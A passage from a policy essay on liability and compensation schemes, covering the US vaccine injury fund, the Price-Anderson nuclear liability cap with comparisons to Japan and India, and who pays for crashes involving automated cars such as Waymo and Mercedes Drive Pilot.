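Israel does not publish its settlements, and some of the people Kamin-Friedman and Davidovitch interviewed feared that doing so would put parents off vaccination. A doctor at the health ministry thought the secrecy made people more suspicious. Kamin-Friedman and Davidovitch agree with the doctor and recommend publishing the payments with an explanation of the science. That seems right, if only because secret payments look much worse once somebody discovers them. Whether the explanation would reassure anyone also appears to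 be untested.

The dispute has sharpened since Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, became US health secretary in 2025. That July he called the fund broken, saying it was slow and turned away people who deserved payment, and promised to overhaul it. The Jerusalem Post reports that in October 2026 he launched a wider effort to document health problems reported after vaccination. It includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report such problems, a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to a federal database, and a requirement that electronic health records include them.

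Better records could be valuable, since careful monitoring revealed the paralysis cases in 1976. But paying for reports will produce more of them even if vaccines have not become more dangerous, just as refunds on Eachnet gave cheated buyers a new reason to complain. A rise in reports therefore would not necessarily mean a rise in injuries.

Kennedy's other changes could affect the fund less directly, because it covers vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, although a federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March. A vaccine already on the injury table stays there until the health department formally removes it. If the department did so, people injured by that vaccine would lose their no-fault payments and its makers would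 lose their protection from lawsuits, neither of which existed in the early 1980s.

The department could also add injuries to the table. In 2009 and 2010, special masters rejected the test cases for more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. If autism were added to the table, the law would presume that the vaccine had caused it in any case that met the time limit, and each payment would look like an official admission that vaccines cause autism. Paying another 5,000 claims at the fund's average award would cost $2 billion, two-fifths of what it has awarded since 1988. Congress would then have to raise the tax or let the fund run down, which would leave less for people whom vaccines really had injured.

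## Nuclear liability caps: were more plants built than their safety justified?

Vaccines injure people one at a time, so a tax of 75 cents can pay for the harm, but a reactor accident could harm thousands of people at once and cost more than any electricity company owns. Congress therefore combined a compensation guarantee with a liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The US Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) gives the Act's aims as protecting the public and encouraging the nuclear industry. Critics think the cap spared owners so much of the cost of an accident that they built plants that were not worth their risk.

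### Who would pay after an accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out where the money would come from after an accident at a large American reactor:

1. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays first.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the remaining damage equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor.
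3. A surcharge of 5 per cent can raise this to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The Act doesn't say where that money would come from.

After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to new reactors licensed through 2065, and each reactor stays covered for as long as it runs.

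The largest payout so far, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and the families returned several thousand dollars they had not spent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

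After a much larger accident, victims might wait a long time for compensation, because owners need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year and a full contribution would take almost seven years. In *Nuclear Power*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Koplow (2011) calculated that this delay reduced the value of the $12.7 billion then available to about $8.5 billion. Koplow also doubts that every owner would pay. By 2004, stand-alone companies with limited liability owned nearly 30 per cent of American reactors. Insurers ask the parent companies for guarantees, but no court has tested these guarantees.

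Much of the responsibility for compensating victims of a nuclear accident has shifted from taxpayers to the industry. In 1957 the limit was $560 million, of which taxpayers guaranteed $500 million. By 1978 reactor owners would have contributed $315 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. For large reactors, the industry now funds all compensation up to the cap.

Reactors of less than 100 megawatts still have something close to the old arrangement. Their owners do not contribute to the shared payment and need at most $74 million of insurance. The government would pay for further damage up to $560 million, the same figure as in 1957. Liability is capped at that amount. One proposed design puts six 77-megawatt reactors in a single plant, and under these rules one $74 million policy would cover all six.

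### What the courts accepted in Duke Power

In 1973, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to have the cap struck down. To bring the case, they had to show that the Act was harming them. They argued that without the Act, the plants would not be built, and so would not warm their lakes or release small amounts of radiation. The trial judge agreed in a 1977 ruling, which Environmental Law Reporter reprinted as *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977).

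The judge relied heavily on what the industry had told Congress. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, a vice president of General Electric said he would have to recommend halting work on the company's Dresden power station if no legislation passed. In 1975, when the Act was up for renewal, a maker of very small reactor parts said that without protection it would probably stop bidding for the work. Duke wrote to Congress that a major supplier's proposed contract would lapse if the Act expired.

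Duke's vice president, W. S. Lee, was less categorical in court. He said he would have recommended building even without the Act, but feared that suppliers and investors would see the danger differently and withdraw. The judge found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the cap, and ruled the cap unconstitutional. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that finding but upheld the cap.

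Everyone involved had a reason to slant their account. The companies that spoke to Congress wanted it to renew a law that protected them. In court, Duke wanted the case thrown out, so it had reason to play down its need for the cap, while opponents of nuclear power had to argue that the industry depended on it. Still, Lee's account is believable because it explains why even a confident company might need a cap. A firm selling a few thousand dollars' worth of bolts has little to gain from staying in the market and no way to insure against being sued over a catastrophe.

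Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that Duke needed a limit as low as $560 million, because it compares the Act with no protection at all. The judge said it made no difference that some other form of insurance or indemnity might have been available. Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988, and existing reactors kept running.

The finding also leaves open whether fewer reactors would have been built without the Act. The Act's defenders argued that if private companies had refused to build them, the government would have done so itself. The Supreme Court dismissed this as speculation because private companies did run the plants affecting these residents. That was enough to decide who could sue, but estimating how many extra reactors the Act led to, if any, requires knowing what the government would have done.

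A plant that needed the cap may still have been worth building. Vice President Dick Cheney once said that without the Act "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants." The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the policy magazine Regulation (2002) that this might be true but was no argument for renewal, since a government can't sensibly subsidise something merely because nobody would do it otherwise. But needing the Act doesn't show that a plant shouldn't be built either, because that depends on the benefits to everyone else, as with the firm facing a rare $10 billion disaster.

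### Estimating the hidden subsidy

A liability cap saves plant owners the premium they would otherwise pay to insure against damage above the cap. Nobody sells that insurance, so economists must estimate its price.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started from the insurance that owners bought. In the version of the calculation given in later work, the premium implied that insurers expected to pay about $280,000 a year per reactor for the first $160 million of damage. Government experts put the yearly chance of an accident costing at least $10 billion at 8 in 10 million. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to both estimates, running from small, frequent accidents to large, rare ones, and used it to calculate the average damage above the cap.

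Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that the insurance policy paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it covered only accidents with total damage below $160 million. Part of each premium therefore paid for the biggest accidents, which left less to pay for medium-sized ones, so medium-sized accidents had to be rarer than Dubin and Rothwell thought. The correction cut their estimates by a factor of four to ten.

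The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used engineers' studies of how reactors fail, not insurance premiums. It took the probability of a deadly accident from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from a model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

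The table also includes a 1975 estimate by Congress's audit office, as reported by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The last column uses the Congressional Budget Office's figure that an extra $6 million a year adds 1 per cent to the cost of a new plant, which implies a full cost of about $600 million a year. The dollar figures are as published, but the percentages are adjusted for inflation, which makes the 1990 and 1998 estimates roughly 1.8 times as large in 2006 dollars.

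| Estimate | Liability limit | Subsidy per reactor-year | Share of a new plant's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office, 1975 | $560 million | $0.3–0.4 million | Under 0.1% |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million | 18% |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $21 million | 6% |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million | 4% |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.7% |
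| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million | 0.1% |

The two estimates based on premiums are probably too high, even after the correction. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) estimates that raising the limit from $560 million to $7 billion cuts the subsidy by $11 million per reactor-year. That $11 million should equal the average yearly damage per reactor that falls between the two limits. Damage in that range can't exceed $6.44 billion per accident, so each reactor would need to have an accident costing more than $560 million at least once in about 600 years, or once in about 840 if 30 per cent of the subsidy is insurers' overheads. With around 100 reactors, the United States should then have had four to six such accidents since 1988, but it has had none. Dubin and Rothwell's original figures imply about one every two years across the country.

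The method's results seem to depend too little on experts' estimates of how likely an accident is. Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied it to a Canadian reactor, assuming a worst-case accident costing $10 billion. Making that accident ten times as likely raised the estimated subsidy by only about a tenth, much less than one would expect.

Heyes later disowned both sets of figures because they assume that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe and has set the premium accordingly. "Of course, no such person exists," Heyes wrote, adding that the true subsidy might well be ten times the corrected estimate. The accident record makes a tenfold increase hard to believe for the pre-1988 figure, though it can't rule out a larger subsidy from accidents too rare to have happened yet.

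The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $600,000 a year doesn't match the risk the agency describes. A $500 billion accident happening 3 times in 100 million years works out at $15,000 a year, and the agency's explanation doesn't account for the difference. Engineers' estimates of the odds can also leave out possible accidents. In the Duke Power case, a government witness conceded that a study of reactor safety had found some 130,000 possible accident sequences and narrowed them to the ten judged most likely.

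A rough estimate based on past accidents falls between the two methods' estimates. Chernobyl and Fukushima were two catastrophes in around 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one in 10,000. If an American reactor had the same chance of a $100 billion accident, the damage above today's cap would average about $8 million per reactor per year. American reactors are probably safer than Chernobyl's was, but two accidents are too few to estimate any rate with much confidence.

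Koplow gives a much wider range, 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $8 million to $200 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time. The top of the range comes from Heyes's magazine article, whose figures per kilowatt-hour don't match the dollar estimates they supposedly summarise. Even the corrected estimate of $13.3 million works out at less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

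### How many extra plants could the cap explain?

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that electricity from a new nuclear plant would cost about 30 per cent more than electricity from a conventional coal or gas plant. Closing that gap would take a subsidy of nearly $140 million a year per reactor. The liability cap would be worth that much only if each reactor had a 1 in 600 chance every year of an accident costing $100 billion, which would mean such an accident somewhere in the United States about every six years.

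If the cap is worth $8 million a year, it would reduce the cost of a new plant by little more than 1 per cent. It matters more to an old reactor whose construction is already paid for. Koplow's figures imply that running such a reactor cost about $160 million a year around 2010, so $8 million would be 5 per cent of that. The saving could keep a few struggling reactors open.

The cap could have affected more decisions to build in the 1960s and 1970s, when utilities ordered most American reactors. The limit stayed at $560 million from the start until 1988, while consumer prices roughly quadrupled. Nuclear power also looked cheaper in those decades. But Duke told Congress in 1975 that its reactors saved customers a lot of money, and if that was true, a small subsidy would not have determined whether they were built.

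Koplow asks why, if the cap is worth as little as the low estimates suggest, the industry has fought for more than half a century to keep it. One answer is that owners, lenders and suppliers care about the worst case as well as the average. Suppose a parts maker with $20 million in assets earns $50,000 a year from nuclear work, and faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing everything in court. Its average loss is only $200 a year. It would stay in the market if it could buy insurance for even $2,000 a year, but nobody will insure it, so its owner may decide that the work isn't worth the risk. A cap removes this problem at little average cost to the public.

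The industry can be right both that it needed the cap and that the subsidy is small. If so, the accident risk of most plants the cap made possible did not outweigh their benefits. The cap replaced missing insurance, and whether each plant was worth building otherwise depended on its construction cost and on what it replaced. Coal plants also impose costs that their owners don't pay. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a 1992 study that put the harm from existing coal plants in Ontario at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. In most of their own scenarios, the uninsured accident risk of nuclear power was less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

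However, the cap alone can't be enough to get plants built. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S*, a critique of the Act on the law blog Legal Planet, describes American nuclear development as mostly "moribund" for several decades, and the cap was in force throughout.

### Did the cap make reactors less safe?

A liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, as it did for the capped firm that had no reason to run a $3 million safety programme. Heyes and Liston-Heyes argue that it also weakens the incentive to contain an accident, because once the damage exceeds the cap, the owner pays nothing for further damage.

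Suppose a severe accident would do $100 billion of damage to the public and cost the owner $7 billion in lost plant and cleanup. A safety measure that cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 would be worth about $1.07 million a year to the public and the owner combined. It would be worth only about $72,000 a year to the owner, who avoids its own loss and its share of the industry payment. If Congress abolished the cap and the company had assets of $30 billion, the measure would be worth $300,000 a year to the owner. This is about four times as much, but still less than a third of the full benefit, because the company couldn't pay for losses beyond its assets.

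The cap reduces deterrence very little for smaller accidents. The Three Mile Island claims came to well under the limit, so the cap can't have made that accident more likely by reducing the owner's liability.

The trial judge in the Duke Power case thought the cap encouraged "irresponsibility", but conceded that a meltdown would devastate the owner's finances. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the cap didn't weaken the licensing process and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest damages. Nine months later, the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted. The regulator then began to require owners to insure their own sites because it was concerned that they might not be able to pay for a cleanup. It now requires at least $1.06 billion in coverage per site.

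That history suggests that the Court trusted the regulator too readily, but nobody has measured the cap's effect on safety. In a Canadian court case about a similar cap, quoted in *Regulation*, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap must make accidents more likely. He could not say whether by 13 or 35 per cent, and did not believe anyone could. He also cited a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that it weighed costs in its safety decisions and had some discretion over them, even under regulation.

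#### Paying for each other's accidents

The shared payment might make up for some of the lost deterrence. If every owner has to pay up to $165.9 million for each of its reactors when any reactor fails, each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. A company with 12 reactors, as Exelon had in 2009, could owe nearly $2 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Legal Planet argues that pooling has the opposite effect, because owners pay the same whichever plant fails, so they have no financial reason to consider the hazards of their own site. Each argument is right about a different decision. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a severe accident. The owner of one reactor would then pay an average of about $1,700 a year for its own accidents and $156,000 for everyone else's. These payments give the owner almost no reason to improve its own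 plant, but they do give it a reason to support inspections of every plant. An inspection programme that halved the risk would save the industry about $7.5 million a year in shared payments.

American owners inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up in 1979. The shared payment probably wasn't the main reason, since it was then at most $5 million per reactor, while another meltdown could have closed plants across the country. The payment is now more than 30 times as large, which gives owners a stronger reason to keep the inspections strict.

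### Japan: unlimited liability and an operator that couldn't pay

Japan did not cap nuclear operators' liability, but its private utilities still built more than 50 reactors, so companies will sometimes build without a cap. Japanese law did help the industry in other ways. It made the operator alone liable, which protected suppliers, and it provided for state aid after a disaster.

Unlimited liability did not prevent the Fukushima accident. Ramseyer (2012), in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, notes that massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century. He argues that Tokyo Electric built its reactors as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so the company could not cover damages beyond its assets. It eventually owed more than 7.9 trillion yen in compensation, and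 the government had to rescue it. The Wire, an Indian news site, asked whether unlimited liability means anything when the operator can pay so little.

Ramseyer's account fits the theory well, but Tokyo Electric might have built the same plant because its engineers and regulators underestimated the tsunami risk. The company's own losses were enormous, so it would have had good reason to protect the site if it had understood the danger. Unlimited liability doesn't lead a company to guard against a danger it hasn't recognized.

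Japan's experience supports one of the Supreme Court's arguments. The Court held in 1978 that a guaranteed $560 million was a fair substitute for the right to sue a utility whose money might soon run out. Liability for an American accident on the scale of Fukushima, involving three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The damage to the public at Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, so almost half of it would be above the cap, and Congress would consider whether to cover the rest. But victims would have a claim on every reactor owner in the country, which would be worth more than an unlimited claim on one bankrupt company.

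### India: suppliers who stayed away

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped the operator's liability at 1,500 crore rupees, or about $180 million, but let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's briefing *SHANTI Act* says this right of recovery exposed suppliers to open-ended claims and was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. The government set up an insurance pool in 2015 to reassure them, but *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it attracted little interest.

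In December 2025, Parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which opens nuclear power to private companies. Toppo (2025), in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, summarises the changes. Operators can no longer recover money from a supplier on the ground that its equipment was defective. They can do so only if their contract allows it or if somebody caused the accident on purpose. The cap now depends on the size of the reactor:

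| Reactor's heat output | Operator's maximum liability |
|---|---|
| Above 3,600 megawatts | 3,000 crore rupees (about $360 million) |
| 1,500 to 3,600 megawatts | 1,500 crore rupees |
| 750 to 1,500 megawatts | 750 crore rupees |
| 150 to 750 megawatts | 300 crore rupees |
| Up to 150 megawatts | 100 crore rupees (about $12 million) |

These figures, from Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025*, show that the cap doubled for the largest reactors and fell for those producing less than 1,500 megawatts of heat. The government pays the difference between the operator's cap and an overall limit of 300 million Special Drawing Rights, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). That limit is roughly $400 million, about a fortieth of the American total.

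India's experience is good evidence that liability rules affect companies' decisions. Suppliers stayed away from a large market because of a clause that few Indian voters could have described. The clause was not the only obstacle, since reactors are expensive and hard to site anywhere. India still kept building reactors, because the law reserved them for government companies. It had 24 operable reactors when the new law passed, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*. This gives some support to the argument, which the US Supreme Court set aside in 1978, that a government might build reactors when private firms would not.

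The Indian reform also removed a useful incentive for suppliers to check their parts, because a supplier can now be made to pay for a faulty valve only if the operator insists on it in the contract. A large operator buying from several competing suppliers may be able to get such a term, but one that depends on a single foreign company for its whole reactor probably can't.

### Did the public trust nuclear power because of the cap?

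No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether they know about the Price-Anderson Act or feel reassured by it. Polls on why they support or oppose nuclear power suggest that the Act has little influence on their views. In an Ipsos poll of 1,004 adults (2022), supporters most often mentioned low cost (49 per cent) and opponents the risk of accidents (69 per cent). In Bisconti Research's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025), which let people answer in their own words, supporters mainly mentioned the need for energy and opponents the danger.

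The cap could still affect support indirectly by making nuclear electricity cheaper, but a saving of about 1 per cent on the cost of a new plant is too small to explain why half of supporters think of nuclear power as cheap. The guarantee doesn't seem to have calmed opponents either, who still worry about accidents after more than 60 years of promised compensation. They may never have heard of it, or, like many people asked to accept nuclear waste in Switzerland and Nevada, they may not think money settles the question.

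Bisconti Research (2026) polled 1,016 people in May 2026 and found that most were neither firmly for nor firmly against nuclear energy, although 70 per cent would accept a new small reactor beside the existing plant nearest their home. A compensation guarantee might reassure people without firm views. A survey could easily test this by telling one group about the $16.3 billion, telling a second group nothing, and telling a third that the industry owes nothing beyond that sum, then asking everyone the same question.

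For now, Americans are most likely to come across the scheme in the small print of their home insurance. Every property policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents because the Act covers them separately, but a homeowner who read only the policy would conclude that the damage wasn't covered at all.

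## Automated driving: does it matter to users who pays for a crash?

People who get vaccinated or live near a reactor may be harmed by the technology. Someone who buys an automated car may also be held legally responsible if it injures a pedestrian. Car buyers therefore have more reason than most people to care who pays, and they can weigh a promise to cover crash liability against the price of the car. If liability rules change what the public does anywhere, they should do so in the car market.

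The answer depends largely on how much of the driving the car does. At Level 2 on the standard automation scale, the system steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within its area of operation. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 robotaxis in several American cities.

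### Three arrangements

Britain decided who would pay before it had any self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the carmaker. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective, which could take years and require several expert witnesses. Owners who skip a safety-critical software update can lose their own cover, which limits moral hazard. *Liability to Licensing*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, expects the Act to remain the cornerstone of civil liability for automated driving.

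The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with other questions, such as who has committed an offence when a self-driving car runs a red light. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, with exceptions, for instance if the user ignores a request to take over. According to the law firm SHMA, the company that obtained the car's authorisation, usually the manufacturer, is primarily responsible for such offences. A car that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

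No one benefits from the scheme yet. CMS, another law firm, expects all of it, including authorisation, to start in the second half of 2027. In June 2026 the UK government asked the public, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), to comment on the safety principles that will decide which cars qualify. The ten draft principles aim for cars at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

In 2022 Mercedes said it would take full legal responsibility for crashes that happened while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was on (Ro, 2022). But drivers could not use it very often, because in the United States it worked only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in heavy daytime traffic and below 40 mph (Fortune, 2024).

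Mercedes has since paused the system, as Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, attributed the decision to rising costs, changes among suppliers and the few occasions on which anyone could use the system. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes will offer Americans a supervised system while it works on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. BMW has also retreated from Level 3, and Movemnt reports that both companies cited regulation and a lack of demand.

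Tesla leaves responsibility with the driver. PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021) reports that the company took this position after a man using Autopilot crashed into a truck that neither he nor the car had detected. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to watch the road.

| | Who pays an injured pedestrian | Who answers for the driving | Position in 2026 |
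|---|---|---|---|
| **British Acts** | The car's insurer, which can then recover from whoever was at fault | The authorised company | Full scheme expected in late 2027 |
| **Mercedes Drive Pilot** | Mercedes, while the system is on | Mercedes, while the system is on | Paused in the United States |
| **Tesla's supervised system** | The driver or the driver's insurer, unless a court also blames Tesla | The driver | On sale |

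### What buyers say they would pay

Few people can buy a car that drives itself, so researchers ask them to choose between hypothetical cars. In *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers' Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 910 people in five Chinese cities in August and September 2022. Each person made six choices between an ordinary car, an automated car of their own and a shared automated car. The options differed in features such as price, running cost, data privacy and whether the user was liable for crashes. Liang and colleagues then estimated how much extra the average person would pay for each feature of an automated car of their own.

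| Feature | Extra payment (yuan) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better protection of personal data | 30,100 | 23,395 to 36,805 |
| Freedom to do other things on the way | 29,300 | 18,062 to 40,538 |
| No liability for crashes | 28,300 | 18,334 to 38,266 |
| 1,000 yuan less in yearly running costs | 3,500 | 1,483 to 5,517 |
| One minute less to walk after parking | 3,400 | 230 to 6,570 |

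Freedom from liability was worth about $4,000, or 19 per cent of the price of a mid-range car in the experiment. If an automated car cost 30 per cent more than an ordinary one, removing the user's liability would offset more than 60 per cent of the difference. In a shared car, it was worth 0.85 yuan a kilometre, compared with fares of 2 to 3 yuan.

This is a surprisingly large sum. Judging by the running-cost figure, people would pay 28,300 yuan up front to avoid about 8,100 yuan a year in extra costs, a fifth of the annual running cost Liang and colleagues assumed for a mid-range car. Insurance against injuring other people should cost much less than that. People may also have wanted to avoid blame or a court case, or they may have assumed that a car whose user is not liable must be safer, since the descriptions didn't include crash rates.

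A Korean experiment helps to rule out the explanation that people care about the liability rule only because they guess the accident rate from it. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 people to choose between automated cars that differed in price, in who was responsible for an accident and in the yearly probability of having one. A lower probability made people substantially more willing to accept a car, and so did making the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead of the driver. Participants already knew the accident rate, so they seem to value the rule itself. Whether the car would protect its driver or a pedestrian in an unavoidable crash made no significant difference.

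The largest experiment tested other automated products rather than cars. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), written to support a proposed AI liability law that the Commission later withdrew, describes a study of 8,079 people in eight countries. Each participant read an invented article about an accident caused by a self-driving lawnmower, a robot that carries groceries or a smart irrigation system. They then read interviews in which a legal expert explained three liability rules, and answered questions after each one.

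People were less willing to buy the device if, after being injured by it, they would have to prove that somebody else was at fault, and more willing if another party, such as the producer, would be strictly liable. When the victim was a stranger, buyers preferred rules that kept their own liability low. But they also preferred a rule under which the stranger could easily get money from somebody else to one under which the stranger would struggle to get any. Buyers apparently care a little about whether victims are paid, even when it makes no difference to their own costs.

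The design probably exaggerates these effects. Participants had just read about an accident, and they saw all three rules, which encouraged comparison. Few buyers in a showroom have a legal expert with them. In the study, perceived accident risk also had a significant effect on trust, so a better liability rule would not make up for a device that people think is dangerous.

With Drive Pilot, Mercedes offered the freedom from liability that people in surveys say they value, yet it found little demand. But its promise covered only a small part of anyone's driving. If freedom from liability on every journey is worth 28,300 yuan, and traffic jams on approved freeways make up 5 per cent of a driver's miles, the promise is worth about 1,400 yuan, or $200. The survey results may still be accurate for a promise that covers every journey, which no carmaker has yet sold.

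### Do people think victims of automation deserve more?

A promise to pay might reassure people less if they think victims of automated cars deserve more compensation than victims of ordinary drivers, and experiments suggest that people do think this. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes research on cars whose driving is shared between a person and a machine. When each caused the same crash, people blamed the automated system and its manufacturer more than they blamed the driver, and thought the automated system's victim should receive more compensation.

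This could make liability expensive for the makers of safe cars. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries over some distance, and courts award $100,000 for each, or $1 million in total. If an automated car causes 5 injuries over the same distance but juries award $200,000 for each, its maker owes the same $1 million. An insurer that bases premiums on expected awards would then give buyers no discount for choosing the safer car.

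Exempting users from liability may not spare them blame. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 people, on how much responsibility people assign to the occupants of driverless cars that cause harm. Participants did not think the occupants had more control over the driving, but they did think the occupants should have foreseen what might happen when they chose to use such a car. Britain's 2024 Act will protect users from prosecution, but other people will probably still blame them.

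Cho (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, has registered a plan to test whether information about the purpose of liability law changes how much liability people assign after a crash. The 4,200 participants in one arm will watch a video before deciding. If learning that liability also prevents accidents makes people less harsh towards automated cars, governments could increase acceptance of these cars without weakening the law.

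### Are makers that accept liability safer?

As with the chainsaw makers, whether a carmaker's promise to pay signals safety depends partly on how much it covers. Suppose buyers will pay $1,000 a year more for a car whose maker accepts liability, and that a safe system causes 4 cents of harm a mile and an unsafe one 20 cents.

| Miles covered per year | Cost to safe maker | Cost to unsafe maker | Would the unsafe maker copy the promise? |
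|---|---|---|---|
| 500, in slow traffic | $20 | $100 | Yes |
| 10,000, on all roads | $400 | $2,000 | No |

If buyers paid less for the narrow promise, as they should, copying it would be less profitable. But crashes in slow traffic are rarely severe, so the narrow promise would also cost the maker less than the table suggests. A pledge like Mercedes' is therefore decent evidence that the maker trusts its car in a traffic jam below 40 mph, but hardly any evidence that it trusts the car at 70 mph.

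Drive Pilot's accident record is also too limited to show whether its maker was careful. When Fortune reported on the system in April 2024, California's motor vehicle department knew of one car sold there with it. Even a careless maker would probably have had no serious crashes with so few cars in such mild conditions.

S&P Global (2026) links the narrow limits of Level 3 systems to manufacturers accepting liability while the systems are on. International rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but only a few countries, including Germany, have adopted the change. Level 2 systems, where the driver remains responsible, face fewer legal hurdles, and makers can offer their features much more widely. Makers therefore seem to respond to liability partly by restricting where a system works, as the third view predicts. This is safer for everyone on the road, unless the same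 makers sell a supervised system for the other roads and leave the risk with the driver.

Waymo has a much longer record, and on harder roads. Its cars carry passengers through ordinary city streets with nobody at the wheel, so there is no driver to blame. An early study of its insurance claims covered 3.8 million miles, and a later one by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered more than 25 million. The later study found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would have had, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86 and 90 per cent compared with newer cars that have features such as automatic emergency braking.

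Claims are a good measure for this purpose because they reflect who was held responsible, not just who was in a crash. But injury claims are rare and slow to settle. Waymo had 2 where human drivers would have had about 26. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent.

Later crash data have made chance a much less likely explanation. By September 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, with 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is about 185 such crashes instead of 1,025. In July 2026 a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, though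 Austin was an exception, as Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports.

The other cities differed too. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. An insurer that used the Phoenix figure to set a discount for San Francisco would expect crashes at 24 per cent of the human rate instead of 65 per cent, and so would underestimate them by almost two-thirds.

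That may be why insurers remain cautious. Their trade body, NAMIC, says they still need credible data on repair costs and on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before they can charge differently for automated miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Until then, buyers will learn little about an automated car's safety from its premium.

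Waymo's safety record is what one would expect if only safe makers could afford to be liable, but Waymo is a single company. Its former rival Cruise was just as exposed to lawsuits over its driverless taxis. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the following year Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service. Liability may have helped to force Cruise out of the market, but it did not keep unsafe cars off the road before the crash. Cruise's liability would therefore have been little evidence to passengers that its taxis were safe.

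### Why drivers trust driver assistance too much

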